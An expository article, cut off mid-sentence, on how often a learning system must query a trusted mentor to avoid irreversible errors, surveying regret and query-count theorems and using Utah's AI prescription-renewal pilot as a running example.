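# How often a learner must ask a trusted policy for help, and what the asking costs its human supervisors

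## A learner, a trusted policy and the choice to ask

A machine that learns on the job will eventually face a situation unlike any it has seen before. One way to keep it safe is to let it consult a person or program that people already trust. Researchers have studied this arrangement since the 1990s, mostly within reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the consequences of its own actions. A policy is any rule that picks an action for each situation, whether a doctor or a piece of software applies it. Researchers call a *trusted policy* a mentor, an advisor, a demonstrator or an expert. A *query* is one request to the trusted policy, which answers with the action it would take in the current situation.

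One working example is in Utah, where the AI service Doctronic has taken prescription renewal requests for about 190 medicines since January 2026, at $4 each, under a state programme that waives certain rules for new technology. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the service is designed so that the company's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. From then on, the system works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. In July, however, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that doctors were still reviewing every order.

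Any such scheme must trade off two quantities. *Regret* is how much worse the learner does than the trusted policy would have done in its place, which in Utah means mostly the harm from renewals that a doctor would have refused. The *query count* is the expected number of requests to the trusted policy over the whole deployment, and the *query rate* is that number divided by the number of decisions. Sending every case to a physician would bring regret to zero but leave the AI with nothing to do, while sending none would leave patients exposed to whatever risk remains. In the pilot's first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So in six or seven of every hundred cases, the system favoured a renewal that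 the doctor did not endorse. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the figure illustrates the problem but is not a reliable measure of it.

### Why trial and error fails

Most learning algorithms with performance guarantees rely on trying every action often enough to find out which ones work. This is fine if a bad try leads to only one bad outcome, but not if the learner can make an *irreversible error*, a mistake that later good actions can't make up for.

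Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". The learner starts with two actions. One leads to Heaven, a state that gives a high reward (say 1) at every later step, and the other leads to Hell, where the reward is always low (say 0). Nothing about the starting state reveals which action is which. Suppose the learner picks Action 1 with probability p, and let T be the *horizon*, the total number of decisions it faces. If Action 1 leads to Heaven, the expected regret is (1 − p)(T − 1). If Action 1 leads to Hell, it is p(T − 1). The two sum to T − 1 whatever p is, so in at least one of these worlds the expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2, half of the reward available. Learning after the first action cannot reduce this loss, because that action determines every later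 reward.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same point with two environments that differ only in which action is fatal, and calls the fatal state a *trap*. Theorists have usually avoided dealing with traps. Some assume that the environment has none. Others reset the learner to its starting state at intervals, so that no action has permanent consequences. Still others grade the learner only on how well it does from its current state, so a learner in Hell scores perfectly from the second step on, because every action there is equally useless. Kosoy observes that algorithms with good guarantees of this last kind eventually enter every trap they encounter.

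*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a formal version of this worry. An asymptotically optimal agent is guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in any environment it is placed in, and to keep that guarantee it has to keep testing possibilities. The paper proves that, unless the environment offers the prospect of near-maximal reward forever, any event, including the agent's destruction, will either happen to the agent or stop being regularly within its reach.

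With access to a trusted policy, the learner can solve Heaven or Hell with one query. It asks at the first step, sees which action the trusted policy takes, and copies it, so its regret is zero. The query gives the learner information about an action without anyone having to try it. Kosoy argues for getting that information from a person for practical reasons. People already know a great deal about which actions are fatal in their jobs, but much of this knowledge is intuitive, and Kosoy expects answering questions as they come up to be easier than writing it out as a formal specification.

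Asking for help is only as good as the trusted policy. Kosoy requires an advisor who never enters a trap and who takes the best action with at least some small probability. Plaut and colleagues require neither and measure regret against what the trusted policy does, so a learner who faithfully copies a reckless supervisor has no regret. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), suggests that it may be better to avoid the application altogether if there is no mentor who is almost always safe.

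Heaven or Hell is also an easy case for the learner, because it contains only one dangerous decision. A learner that keeps meeting new dangerous decisions must keep asking for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, without further assumptions, no learner can both ask rarely and match a safe mentor.

### One round of the protocol

The theory cuts a deployment into T rounds, and every round runs in the same order.

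1. The learner observes the present state.
2. It decides whether to ask, going by that state and by its record of earlier rounds.
3. If it asks, it sees the action that the trusted policy would take in this state. Then it acts.
4. It adds the state, its own action and the answer, if there was one, to the record.

In the model of Plaut and colleagues, a learner that does not query in a given round learns nothing about whether it acted well. They assume that it never observes rewards, reasoning that in life we see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. A query therefore both prevents a possible mistake and provides the learner's only feedback. The assumption is restrictive, since a real system would surely notice some near misses, but a guarantee proved under it does not depend on feedback that may never arrive.

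Papers differ on whether the learner can depart from the answer it receives. In Kosoy's version, asking is an extra action called *delegation*, in which the advisor acts in the learner's place and the learner watches the action and its result. In the four steps above, the learner sees the answer before anyone acts and could depart from it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) lets the learner correct an expert's answer after requesting it. This is sensible for ordinary prediction errors, but where errors are irreversible it weakens the protection that asking provides, because the learner has to know when it knows better than the expert.

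The timing of the answer matters more. In the first phase of Utah's pilot, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes out, so a wrong decision only takes up the physician's time. In the later phase, the physician reviews it afterwards, when a wrong decision may already have given a patient a dangerous combination of drugs. Labelling afterwards can teach a learner just as much as asking beforehand, and much of the standard theory of *online learning* (learning from a stream of cases while acting on them) assumes that the learner guesses and then sees the right answer. This reduces future mistakes but cannot undo the present one, which is why models with irreversible errors provide the answer before the learner acts.

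A second distinction is whether an action affects later cases. In one-off deferral it does not. Misreading one patient's X-ray, for example, does not change the next patient's X-ray. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains a classifier, which labels the case, together with a rejector, which decides whether to pass it to the expert instead. If each consultation carries a fee, the learner should consult when the expected drop in error exceeds the fee, since there are no later effects to weigh.

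In sequential deferral, each action changes the next state. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, describe a machine policy that recommends keeping a patient on pills when the clinician would switch to an injection. On any one visit the difference may look too small to justify calling the clinician, but by the time it looks large, it may be too late for switching to help. Their method therefore compares having the clinician decide now with letting the machine decide for one more step, allowing for later calls to the clinician in both cases. It defers now if waiting is sufficiently likely to be worse by more than the penalty for calling the clinician. Joshi and colleagues note that deferring too late risks irreversible harm, while deferring too early adds to the expert's workload.

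### States, rewards and two standards of regret

The usual model of sequential decisions is the *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), a reward for each step, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Heaven or Hell is a Markov decision process with three states. Most earlier guarantees cover only processes in which the learner can get from any state to any other. Heaven or Hell does not meet that condition because Hell has no exit.

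Regret in such a process compares two separate runs from the same start. It is the total reward that the trusted policy would expect to collect over T steps, minus the total that the learner expects to collect. Because the runs are separate, a learner who falls into Hell at the first step pays for it at every step after. (Kosoy compares the learner with an optimal policy instead and gives later rewards less weight, so Kosoy's numbers and those of Plaut and colleagues are not directly comparable.)

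Regret is *sublinear* when it grows more slowly than T, so that the average per step shrinks to zero. For example, a regret of √T is 10 over 100 steps and 1,000 over a million. Regret is *subconstant* when the total shrinks to zero as the horizon lengthens, as 1/√T does. Losses accumulate during a run, but a longer run can still end with a smaller total because the learner knows T beforehand and is more cautious when T is larger. A learner with a million decisions ahead counts fewer states as familiar, and asks more often in total, than one with a hundred.

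Plaut, Zhu and Russell let the payoff at each step be the chance of avoiding disaster at that step, given that none has happened yet. The stricter standard is needed because the chance of getting through the whole deployment is then the product of the payoffs, while ordinary regret adds up the shortfalls. If the trusted policy is perfectly safe and a learner runs a risk of 1/√T at each of T steps, the learner's regret is T × 1/√T = √T, which is sublinear, and its average regret is 1/√T, which vanishes as T grows. The table compares this learner with a far more careful one, whose risk per step is 1/(T√T) and whose total regret is therefore 1/√T. The figures are calculated from these definitions.

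| Horizon T | Average regret, risk 1/√T per step | Chance of no disaster | Average regret, risk 1/(T√T) per step | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.003% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1% | about 2 in 10^44 | 0.0001% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | below 1 in 10^434 | 0.0000001% | 99.9% |

The less careful learner meets the textbook standard for successful learning, yet it is almost certain to end in disaster. Even total regret that stays constant as the horizon grows is too high. If the risk of disaster is 1/T at each of T steps, the total is always 1, and the chance of avoiding disaster levels off at about 37% as T increases.

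### What lets a learner stop asking

Since a learner in a rich environment will almost never see exactly the same state twice, it can become self-sufficient only by carrying answers over from one state to another. *Local generalization* is the assumption that it may do so between neighbours. Write μ(s, a) for the chance of avoiding disaster when the learner takes action a in state s, and π(s) for the trusted policy's action there. The assumption is that for any two states s and s′

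|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

This means that if the learner, in state s, takes the action that the trusted policy chose in s′, the loss in safety is at most L times the distance between s and s′. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm across and the other 3.1 mm. If L were 0.02 per millimetre (a made-up figure), reusing advice about the smaller spot for the larger one would reduce safety by at most 0.002.

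One objection is that risk might jump at 3 mm. Plaut and colleagues answer that the two spots would then not really be similar, and a better encoding of the situation would place them far apart. This defends the theorem, but it helps the patient only if someone has the better encoding or the learner can at least tell when a state is far from everything in its record. For that, the learner needs only to measure the distance from its current state to the nearest state in which the trusted policy chose the action it is considering. It doesn't need the value of L or an explicit encoding. When the distance exceeds a *familiarity threshold*, ε, the learner asks for help. The loss from a mistake in a familiar state is then at most L × ε. Plaut and colleagues concede that measuring these distances without error amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and that building one remains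 a major open problem.

Distance limits how bad one wrong guess can be, but the number of wrong guesses depends on how many different policies could be the trusted one. The theory assumes a known set of candidates, the *policy class*, and usually also *realizability*, which means that the trusted policy is among them. Two measures of how hard a class is to learn recur in the bounds, and one toy example illustrates both. Suppose the state is a kidney-function score between 0 and 1, and each candidate policy renews the prescription if the score is at or above that policy's single cut-off and withholds it otherwise.

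The *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set of states on which the candidates can produce every possible assignment of the two actions. For a single score, either action is possible, depending on the cut-off. For two scores, no cut-off renews for the patient with the lower score and withholds from the patient with the higher one, so the VC dimension is 1.

The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on even the best learner, choosing each state based on what came before and keeping every answer consistent with some candidate. Suppose the cut-off must take one of eight values. The adversary presents a score in the middle, declares the learner's guess wrong, and is left with four candidates, then two, then one. This forces three mistakes, so the dimension is 3. If the cut-off can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the halving never ends and the dimension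 is infinite, though the VC dimension is still 1. The measure is useful because, as Nick Littlestone showed in 1988, under realizability a learner that sees the right answer after every guess can limit its mistakes to d in a class of Littlestone dimension d, however long the sequence.

Patients do not arrive in the order of a binary search. The assumption of *smooth inputs* reflects this without requiring that every state be drawn from one fixed distribution. The adversary chooses a probability distribution for the next state, but it can give no region more than 1/σ times the probability that a fixed baseline, such as the uniform distribution, would give it. At σ = 1 the adversary must use the baseline, and as σ nears zero it can aim almost anywhere. In the cut-off game with σ = 0.1, the range of scores still in doubt after ten halvings is about 0.001 wide, so the next patient falls inside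 it with a probability below 1%, and the adversary's strategy gradually stops working. This is why a finite VC dimension is enough when inputs are smooth, whereas an unrestricted adversary calls for a finite Littlestone dimension. Plaut and colleagues prove that average regret and query rate can both go to zero under either pair of conditions, together with local generalization.

### Where the idea came from

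Kosoy credits the phrase "ask for help" to Jeffery Clouse, citing a work of 1997. The research goes back at least to Clouse's University of Massachusetts dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996). According to *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), Clouse's learner estimated how much reward each action would bring and asked for help when the estimates were close together. In 2007, Chernova and Veloso added a different trigger, the distance from the present state to the nearest one already visited. A learner may strongly prefer one action in a state unlike any it has visited, so that only the distance rule would make it ask, and this is the dangerous case when errors are irreversible. The familiarity threshold in the recent proofs derives from the distance rule.

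Researchers also added queries to imitation learning, in which a system copies an expert's behaviour without any reward signal. In the active version that Judah and colleagues proposed in 2014, the learner selects states from simulated runs and asks what the expert would do there. This reduces the expert's effort, but it requires a simulator, and the learner doesn't ask questions during live operation. Learning to defer developed separately, in classification, with work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020.

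Amir and colleagues also measured the teacher's attention separately from the advice the teacher gave. Earlier work had the teacher watch the learner continuously but counted only the teacher's interventions. Amir and colleagues counted the states the teacher had to look at and measured how long the teaching period lasted, noting that the right measure depends on the job. A person helping an autonomous car improve is in the car anyway, so the number of states they must look at matters far more than the length of the period. For an expert who comes to a laboratory to train a robot, the length of the period matters far more. *Agents Teaching Agents*, a survey by Leno Da Silva, Warnell and colleagues, adds that human teachers tire of frequent requests and that their instruction can suffer as a result.

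To turn a query count into a labour cost, a planner also needs the *handling time*, the minutes a supervisor spends answering a query, and the *standby time*, the minutes spent available but not answering. A backup driver who takes over twice in a shift has still worked the whole shift. In Utah, there were 2,317 requests from January through September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to data obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, published by the radio station KUER and relayed by Nonalgorithmic. Those totals don't include how many of the other requests reached a physician or how long each one took.

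## Proof that too few queries can make failure nearly certain

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that a learner cannot, in general, safely ask for help less and less often as it gains experience. If the trusted policy can be arbitrarily complicated, then for any learner whose number of queries grows sublinearly in the number of steps T, the worst-case expected regret goes to 1 as T grows. Regret here is the trusted policy's chance of getting through all T steps without a disaster, minus the learner's chance, so a regret of 1 means that the trusted policy never fails and the learner always does.

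The other conditions favour the learner. Each state is a single number between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely at every step, and earlier steps don't affect later ones. Local generalization holds, and the learner may even know the constant L and the whole sequence of states in advance.

### A trusted policy made of independent sections

The proof constructs an environment in which an answer is useful only near the state where the learner asked for it.

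1. Cut the interval from 0 to 1 into f equal sections, each 1/f wide.
2. For each section, toss a fair coin to decide which of two actions is correct throughout it. The trusted policy always takes the correct action, which carries no risk.
3. Make the wrong action as dangerous as local generalization allows. Its risk is zero at the borders of the section and rises towards the middle, where it peaks at L/(2f). The average over the section is half the peak, L/(4f).

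The risk has to vanish at the borders because states on either side of a border can be arbitrarily close together. Local generalization limits the loss from using another state's correct action to L times the distance between the two states, so if adjacent sections have opposite correct actions, the wrong action must be almost harmless near their border. In this construction, the risk of the wrong action is exactly L times the distance to the nearest border. Any state with the opposite correct action is at least that far away, so the assumption holds for every outcome of the coin flips. The flips can therefore be independent, which means a query in one section gives no information about the others, and the learner can only guess in sections where it has never asked.

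The number of sections, f, must exceed the query count, since otherwise the learner could ask once in each section and know everything. But adding sections makes each mistake less risky. Suppose f = T, so that there are as many sections as decisions. A learner that chose wrongly at every step, and always at the point of highest risk, would still avoid failure with probability (1 − L/(2T))^T. This tends to e^(−L/2), or 61% when L = 1, so regret could never go much above 39%. For the chance of avoiding failure to fall to zero, f must grow more slowly than T, so that mistakes accumulate faster than the risk of each one shrinks. Plaut, Zhu and Russell set f close to the geometric mean of the query count and T. When the query count is sublinear in T, this mean grows faster than the query count but more slowly than T.

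### A million decisions and a thousand queries

Take T = 1,000,000, L = 1, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries. The queries reach at most 1,000 sections, which leaves at least 9,000 where the learner has to guess. About 900,000 of the million states fall in those sections, and half of the guesses are wrong. That makes 450,000 wrong actions with an average risk of 0.000025 each. The risks add up to 11.25, so the learner's chance of avoiding disaster is about exp(−11.25), or 0.001%, while the trusted policy's chance is 100%. (In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues subtract the logarithms of the two chances instead. On that scale the regret in this example is about 11, and the theorem becomes a statement that regret grows without limit.)

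The 0.001% is an estimate from average losses, and what the proof guarantees at this size is much weaker. Its main lemma, with these numbers, gives the learner at most a 50% chance of avoiding disaster, and it does so for at least 99.8% of the possible coin tosses and state sequences. The proof gives away a factor of two in four places:

- It counts only states in the middle half of a section, at the lowest risk found there.
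- It allows for half the expected number of such states.
- It supposes that the learner's favoured action is wrong in a quarter of the unqueried sections, when the expected share is half.
- Within those sections, it counts only half of the learner's actions as wrong.

Together these divide the exponent by 16, from 11.25 to 0.70, and exp(−0.70) is about 50%. The theorem still holds because the exponent grows without limit as T does.

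Coin tosses can prove a worst-case result because a learner that does badly on average over all the ways the coins can fall must do at least as badly in one of them. That outcome gives the environment the theorem needs. The 99.8% also means that failure is typical within this family of environments, so a learner would need luck to avoid it.

Using twice as many sections as queries does more harm than using ten thousand sections. With q queries, f sections and a horizon of T decisions, the risks add up to about LT(f − q)/(8f²), which is largest when f = 2q. The learner's chance of avoiding disaster is then about exp(−L/(32r)), which depends on the query rate r but not separately on the horizon. The table applies this formula to a million decisions with L = 1. Its figures are calculated from the construction and are not proved bounds.

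| Queries | Query rate | Most harmful number of sections | Learner's chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 | below 1 in 10^13 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 20,000 | about 4% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 200,000 | about 73% |

In the last row, a section receives only five states on average, so a learner that saved its queries for the busiest sections would do somewhat better. As the query rate falls towards zero, so does the learner's chance of avoiding failure. In their published abstract, Plaut, Zhu and Russell present the alternatives as querying at a linear rate or being nearly guaranteed to cause catastrophe, but a linear rate can also be far too low, as the second row shows.

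A learner cannot avoid this result by keeping its average query count low but occasionally asking a great deal. Suppose it averages 1,000 queries per million decisions, and a cut-off stops it at about 31,600. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can far exceed its average, the cut-off takes effect in at most 3.2% of runs. The theorem applies to the learner with the cut-off, and the original learner can do only slightly better.

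### What the learner may assume about the trusted policy

The proof depends on the policy class being unlimited. Given one state from each section, the candidate policies can produce every possible assignment of actions to those states, so the VC dimension of the class is at least f, which is 10,000 in the example and grows without limit as the horizon does. For prescription renewals decided on a kidney-function score, the construction corresponds to a doctor who switches between renewing and withholding thousands of times along the scale. No sensible doctor does that, but a learner that has no information about the policy class cannot rule it out. If the policy is known to have a single cut-off, one "withhold" answer and one "renew" answer determine the action for every score except those between them.

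The theorem also allows a different trusted policy for each horizon, with more sections when the horizon is longer. If the policy kept its 10,000 sections at every horizon, a learner that knew the borders could ask once in each section and never make a mistake, whether it faced a million decisions or a billion. The danger therefore comes from a trusted policy with more independent sections than the learner has queries, not from a long deployment in itself.

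*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 thesis, reaches a related conclusion with a more informative expert, who reports the long-run value of any action the learner asks about. The thesis shows that access to this expert does not improve the statistical guarantees if the expert's policy lies outside the learner's policy class. If the policy lies inside the class, a few queries can eliminate the dependence on one measure of the class's complexity.

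The theorem also assumes that the learner gets no feedback from its own actions. Seeing whether a disaster has occurred would hardly help it. In the example, each section receives about 100 states, and choosing wrongly in all of them would carry only a 0.25% risk of disaster there, so the absence of a disaster is almost no evidence that the learner guessed correctly. If the learner could see the exact risk of each action, however, one action in each unqueried section would show it which choice was correct, and by the same arithmetic its chance of avoiding disaster would rise from 0.001% to about 89%. How far the theorem applies to a real system therefore depends on how much the system can learn from near misses.

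In some jobs the learner can also decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner with no mentor. At each step it either does nothing, for a reward of zero, or follows a preset policy whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Suppose every state lies at distance T from the one familiar point. In one world acting always earns 1, and in another it always earns 1 − LT. The learner cannot tell the two apart without acting. Acting even once risks a loss proportional to T, while never acting avoids that loss but may forgo a total reward of T, so regret grows linearly in T either way.

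### When a single mistake is fatal

Limiting the policy class is not enough without local generalization. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove this with a very simple class of VC dimension 2, in which the trusted policy takes action 1 inside one interval and action 0 everywhere else. The states are again uniform and independent, which is the easiest case of smooth inputs. Without local generalization, risk can jump, so any departure from the trusted policy can cause disaster with certainty. In that case, regret again goes to 1 for every learner with a sublinear query count.

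The proof again divides the line into sections and places the interval in one of them, chosen at random. With 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, the learner has at most a 10% chance of asking in the right one. If it misses and takes action 0 in every section where it hasn't asked, disaster follows as soon as a state falls in the section with the interval, as about 100 of the million states will. If it instead tries action 1 in an unqueried section, it has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being correct. Its chance of avoiding disaster is therefore about 10% at best.

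This learning problem is extremely easy by the usual standards, since the class has a Littlestone dimension of 1 once the sections are fixed. A learner that sees the right answer after every guess can take action 0 until its first mistake and make no more after that, but in this setting the first mistake is fatal.

### How many queries are necessary

None of this determines how many queries a learner needs when it knows a limited policy class and local generalization holds. For T decisions with states on a line, the first algorithm by Plaut, Zhu and Russell needs on the order of T^(5/6) queries, leaving out constants and logarithms. Plaut and colleagues later reduced this to T^(3/4), and no proof shows that 3/4 is the best possible exponent. If the trusted policy changes its action only a bounded number of times along the line, any power of T above one half is enough. For a million decisions,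 these three powers come to 100,000, about 32,000 and a little over 1,000.

The construction with independent sections forces only about d queries, however long the horizon, because a class of VC dimension d allows at most d sections and a learner that asks once in each makes no further errors. The gap between that constant and T^(3/4) remains open. Plaut and colleagues trace their exponent to the number of queries it takes to cover the state space, and they expect that an initial set of recorded data could reduce it significantly. That explains why their algorithm asks so often, but it doesn't prove that every safe algorithm must. They also point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012, in a regret bound for learners whose errors are all recoverable. The match suggests that the exponent might be necessary, but both results are upper bounds and so don't prove it.

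Imitation learning has firmer lower bounds. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves a lower bound that holds even when the learner can actively query the expert. As in an unqueried section, the learner does not know what the expert would do in a state it has not visited. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists the known rates, among them roughly |S|H²/ε expert demonstrations for an expert who always acts the same way in the same state. Here |S| is the number of states, H the length of an episode and ε the acceptable shortfall. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that its lower bound still holds when the learner chooses the episodes in which it queries. But these results concern learners that start over in each episode, so they do not give a minimum number of queries for a single run with irreversible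 errors.

Two other papers have matching upper and lower bounds, but for different quantities. *Active Cost-aware Labeling of Streaming Data* (2023) bounds the combined cost of labels and wrong predictions when inputs come in K types. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies deferral to experts who may have a queue, and shows that regret must grow at least as fast as √(KT) when cases are spread evenly over K levels and K is at most T. A learner could reach either bound with many queries or with few, depending on what each query costs.

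As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a lower bound on queries that narrows the gap for learners facing irreversible errors. It is also unknown whether a finite VC dimension is always enough when an adversary can choose every state exactly. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that it is enough for some classes, including the class of policies with a single cut-off, which has infinite Littlestone dimension.

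## Query bounds when nearby states call for the same action

If the learner knows the policy class and local generalization holds, it can ask less and less often and still be safe. Plaut and colleagues prove this with an algorithm in which the learner predicts what the trusted policy would do, and improves its predictions by checking a random sample of them with that policy. The learner also asks whenever it is about to take an action that the trusted policy has never taken in a nearby state.

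The learner needs both prediction and the distance rule. Suppose the earlier prescription learner, with its single kidney-function score and one unknown cut-off, faces a million decisions, the scores arrive uniformly, and L is 1. With prediction alone, it would make a few hundred wrong decisions, any of which might be fatal. With the distance rule alone, it would lose at most ε per decision. But to keep the total loss below 0.1, ε would have to be one ten-millionth, and covering the line at that spacing could take ten million queries, ten times the number of decisions. With both methods, only the few hundred wrong decisions cause any loss, and each loss is small.

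### The algorithm

Before the first decision, the learner draws up a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the whole class. Every policy in the class must agree with some policy on the list in all but a 1/T share of states. The learner gives each listed policy the same weight and starts with an empty record. It then does the following at each step.

1. It observes the state.
2. It proposes an action at random, in proportion to the weights. If the candidates that favour renewal hold 90% of the weight, it proposes renewal with a probability of 90%.
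3. It looks for the nearest recorded state in which the trusted policy took the proposed action. If there is none within ε, it asks, takes the action in the answer, and records the state and the answer.
4. If there is one within ε, it takes the proposed action.
5. With probability k/T, whatever happened in steps 3 and 4, it obtains the trusted policy's answer for this state. It then divides the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer by e (about 2.72) and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

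Plaut and colleagues call steps 2 and 5 together the default algorithm, and k is the expected number of random checks. The steps here simplify the order slightly, since in their model every answer arrives before the learner acts. Oddly, when a random check in a familiar state contradicts the proposed action, their learner takes that action anyway. The proof holds without the correction, but a real system would presumably make it.

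The learner uses answers from step 3 only to extend the record and answers from step 5 only to change the weights. An answer about an unfamiliar state therefore changes the weights only if the random draw also selects that time step. The proof requires a representative sample to estimate how often the proposals are wrong, and unfamiliar states are not typical of the run.

### How many proposals are wrong

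Plaut and colleagues prove their result with three *reductions*. A reduction turns any solution of one problem into a solution of another, so the guarantee does not depend on the weighting scheme in step 5.

The query bounds start from a learner that sees the right answer after every guess. Under realizability and with smooth inputs, this learner can keep its mistakes over T steps to the order of d log T + 1/σ, where d is the VC dimension of the class and σ measures how smooth the inputs are. If the class has finite Littlestone dimension, the learner can keep its mistakes to at most that dimension, even when an adversary picks every state.

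The first reduction gives this learner only the k randomly chosen steps. It then makes at most about d log k + 1/σ mistakes on those. Each step has the same chance of selection whether or not the proposal is wrong, so every mistake in the sample stands for T/k mistakes in the whole run. The expected number of wrong proposals is therefore at most of the order of

(T/k) × (d log k + 1/σ).

Plaut and colleagues' setting makes k about 31,600 for the prescription learner, or one decision in 32. Using natural logarithms and setting the unstated constants to 1 gives about 11 mistakes in the sample and 360 in the million decisions.

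The number stays this low only because the learner knows a policy class that includes the doctor's policy. If the best candidate on its list disagreed with the doctor in 1% of cases, the learner would make about 10,000 wrong proposals in a million even after finding that candidate. Without realizability, the usual guarantees let mistakes beyond those of the best candidate grow as the square root of the number of steps. Plaut and colleagues note that such guarantees are too weak for their final result. By the arithmetic below, they fail when states have two or more dimensions.

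Using a known class also takes a lot of computation. The learner has to update every policy on a list that may need as many as (41T)^d of them. For a million decisions, that is 41 million policies at d = 1 and about 1.7 × 10^15 at d = 2, although half a million would be enough for a single cut-off and uniform scores. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly for this reason, and point to newer online learning methods that avoid writing out the list.

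### How much harm each one can do

The second reduction adds the distance rule. If the proposal is right, nothing is lost. If it is wrong and the state is unfamiliar, the learner asks and takes the right action after all. That leaves wrong proposals in familiar states, where local generalization limits the loss to L × ε. The total regret is therefore at most

L × ε × (number of wrong proposals).

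In the example, ε is 0.001, so the regret is at most 0.36. The probability that the learner causes a disaster at some point in the million decisions is also at most 0.36 higher than the doctor's.

The learner sometimes asks for help instead of taking the action the default algorithm proposes, and its actions can affect which states come next. A mistake bound for the default algorithm might then not apply to the states it faces. Plaut and colleagues give the default algorithm a simulated history in which it took every action it proposed. They then prove that some adversary obeying the same smoothness limit would have produced that history, so the bound does apply.

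The weak point is the distance measurement, because the learner needs distances even if it has no explicit encoding. A consistent error does limited damage. If measured distances can be as small as half the true ones, each wrong proposal in a familiar state can do up to 2Lε of harm instead of Lε, and a smaller ε makes up for this. Occasional large errors are much worse. Suppose all 360 wrong proposals fall in unfamiliar states and the detector mistakes 1% of those states for familiar ones. Three or four wrong actions would then go ahead, with no limit on the harm each could do.

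Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest using existing methods for detecting unusual inputs, but say it is an open question whether those methods measure distance in a space where local generalization holds. If the methods don't, a detector could do well on standard novelty tests and still miss the differences that matter for safety.

No detector can help if the relevant difference is missing from the state. Imagine two patients with the same kidney score, one of whom takes an interacting drug that is not in the record. The distance between them is zero, so once the learner has seen one patient, it treats the other as familiar at any ε. A doctor who knows about the drug gives different answers for the two, and no policy based on the score alone can match both. Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner observes the full state and knows the policy class, and they say future work could relax both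 assumptions.

### From avoiding disaster to earning reward

So far the guarantee concerns disasters only. The third reduction extends it to total reward in a Markov decision process, without changing the algorithm.

The argument depends on the learner never seeing its payoffs. For each step, choose any set of states and call it a disaster if the next state falls outside that set. The learner behaves in the same way whatever sets one chooses, so its guarantee covers all choices at once. Write R for the limit on total regret from the second reduction. At any step, the learner's chance of being in a given set of states can then fall short of the trusted policy's chance by at most R. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner loses at most R per step from being in worse states, or T × R over the run. Wrong actions in those states cost at most 1 each. The total regret in the decision process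 is therefore at most

T × R + (number of wrong proposals).

In Heaven or Hell, a learner with a 1% chance of choosing the wrong action loses about 1% of all the reward available, so R itself has to go to zero as the horizon grows. If R levelled off at a constant above zero, regret in the decision process would grow in proportion to T. In the running example, T × R is 360,000 out of a possible million, which is a weak guarantee even in one dimension.

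This step adds conditions on the environment. If the learner copies an action from a state at distance x, the probability of any set of next states may change by at most L × x. Because the environment now chooses the states, the smoothness assumption means that no action may lead almost certainly to one particular state among many. If the process is nearly deterministic, the theorem instead requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which the class of single cut-offs does not have.

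### Why the learner may ask twice about the same place

The learner makes k random checks on average. The natural way to bound the number of queries about unfamiliar states is a *packing* argument, based on how many points fit into a space if every two must be more than ε apart. A line of length 1 has room for about 1,000 points more than 0.001 apart. In n dimensions, a region of diameter D has room for on the order of (D/ε)^n points. If every query about an unfamiliar state came from a state more than ε from all the earlier ones, the number of these queries would be at most of this order.

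Plaut, Zhu and Russell warn that a learner can ask repeatedly about nearby states, because it compares its state only with recorded states in which the trusted policy took the action the learner now proposes. Suppose it asks about a patient with a score of 0.5000 and the doctor withholds the prescription. The next patient scores 0.5001, and the learner proposes to renew. If there is no recorded renewal nearby, it asks again, and the doctor withholds again. A third patient at 0.5002 may prompt another query, and this can continue for as long as the learner proposes renewal.

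The solution is to count queries that follow right proposals separately from those that follow wrong ones. Every repeat query in this example follows a wrong proposal, and the first reduction already limits wrong proposals to about 360 in the whole run. So there cannot be many repeat queries, however closely they cluster.

Now take two queries about unfamiliar states in which the proposal was right and the answer was the same, say "renew". Suppose they were within ε of each other. When the learner reached the later state, the earlier one was already in its record with the answer "renew", and "renew" was what it was proposing. It would have treated the state as familiar and not asked. The two states must therefore be more than ε apart, and packing applies to all such queries with the same answer. States with different answers can still be close together, for example on either side of the doctor's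 cut-off, so each action needs its own packing. Writing |A| for the number of actions, the expected query count is at most of the order of

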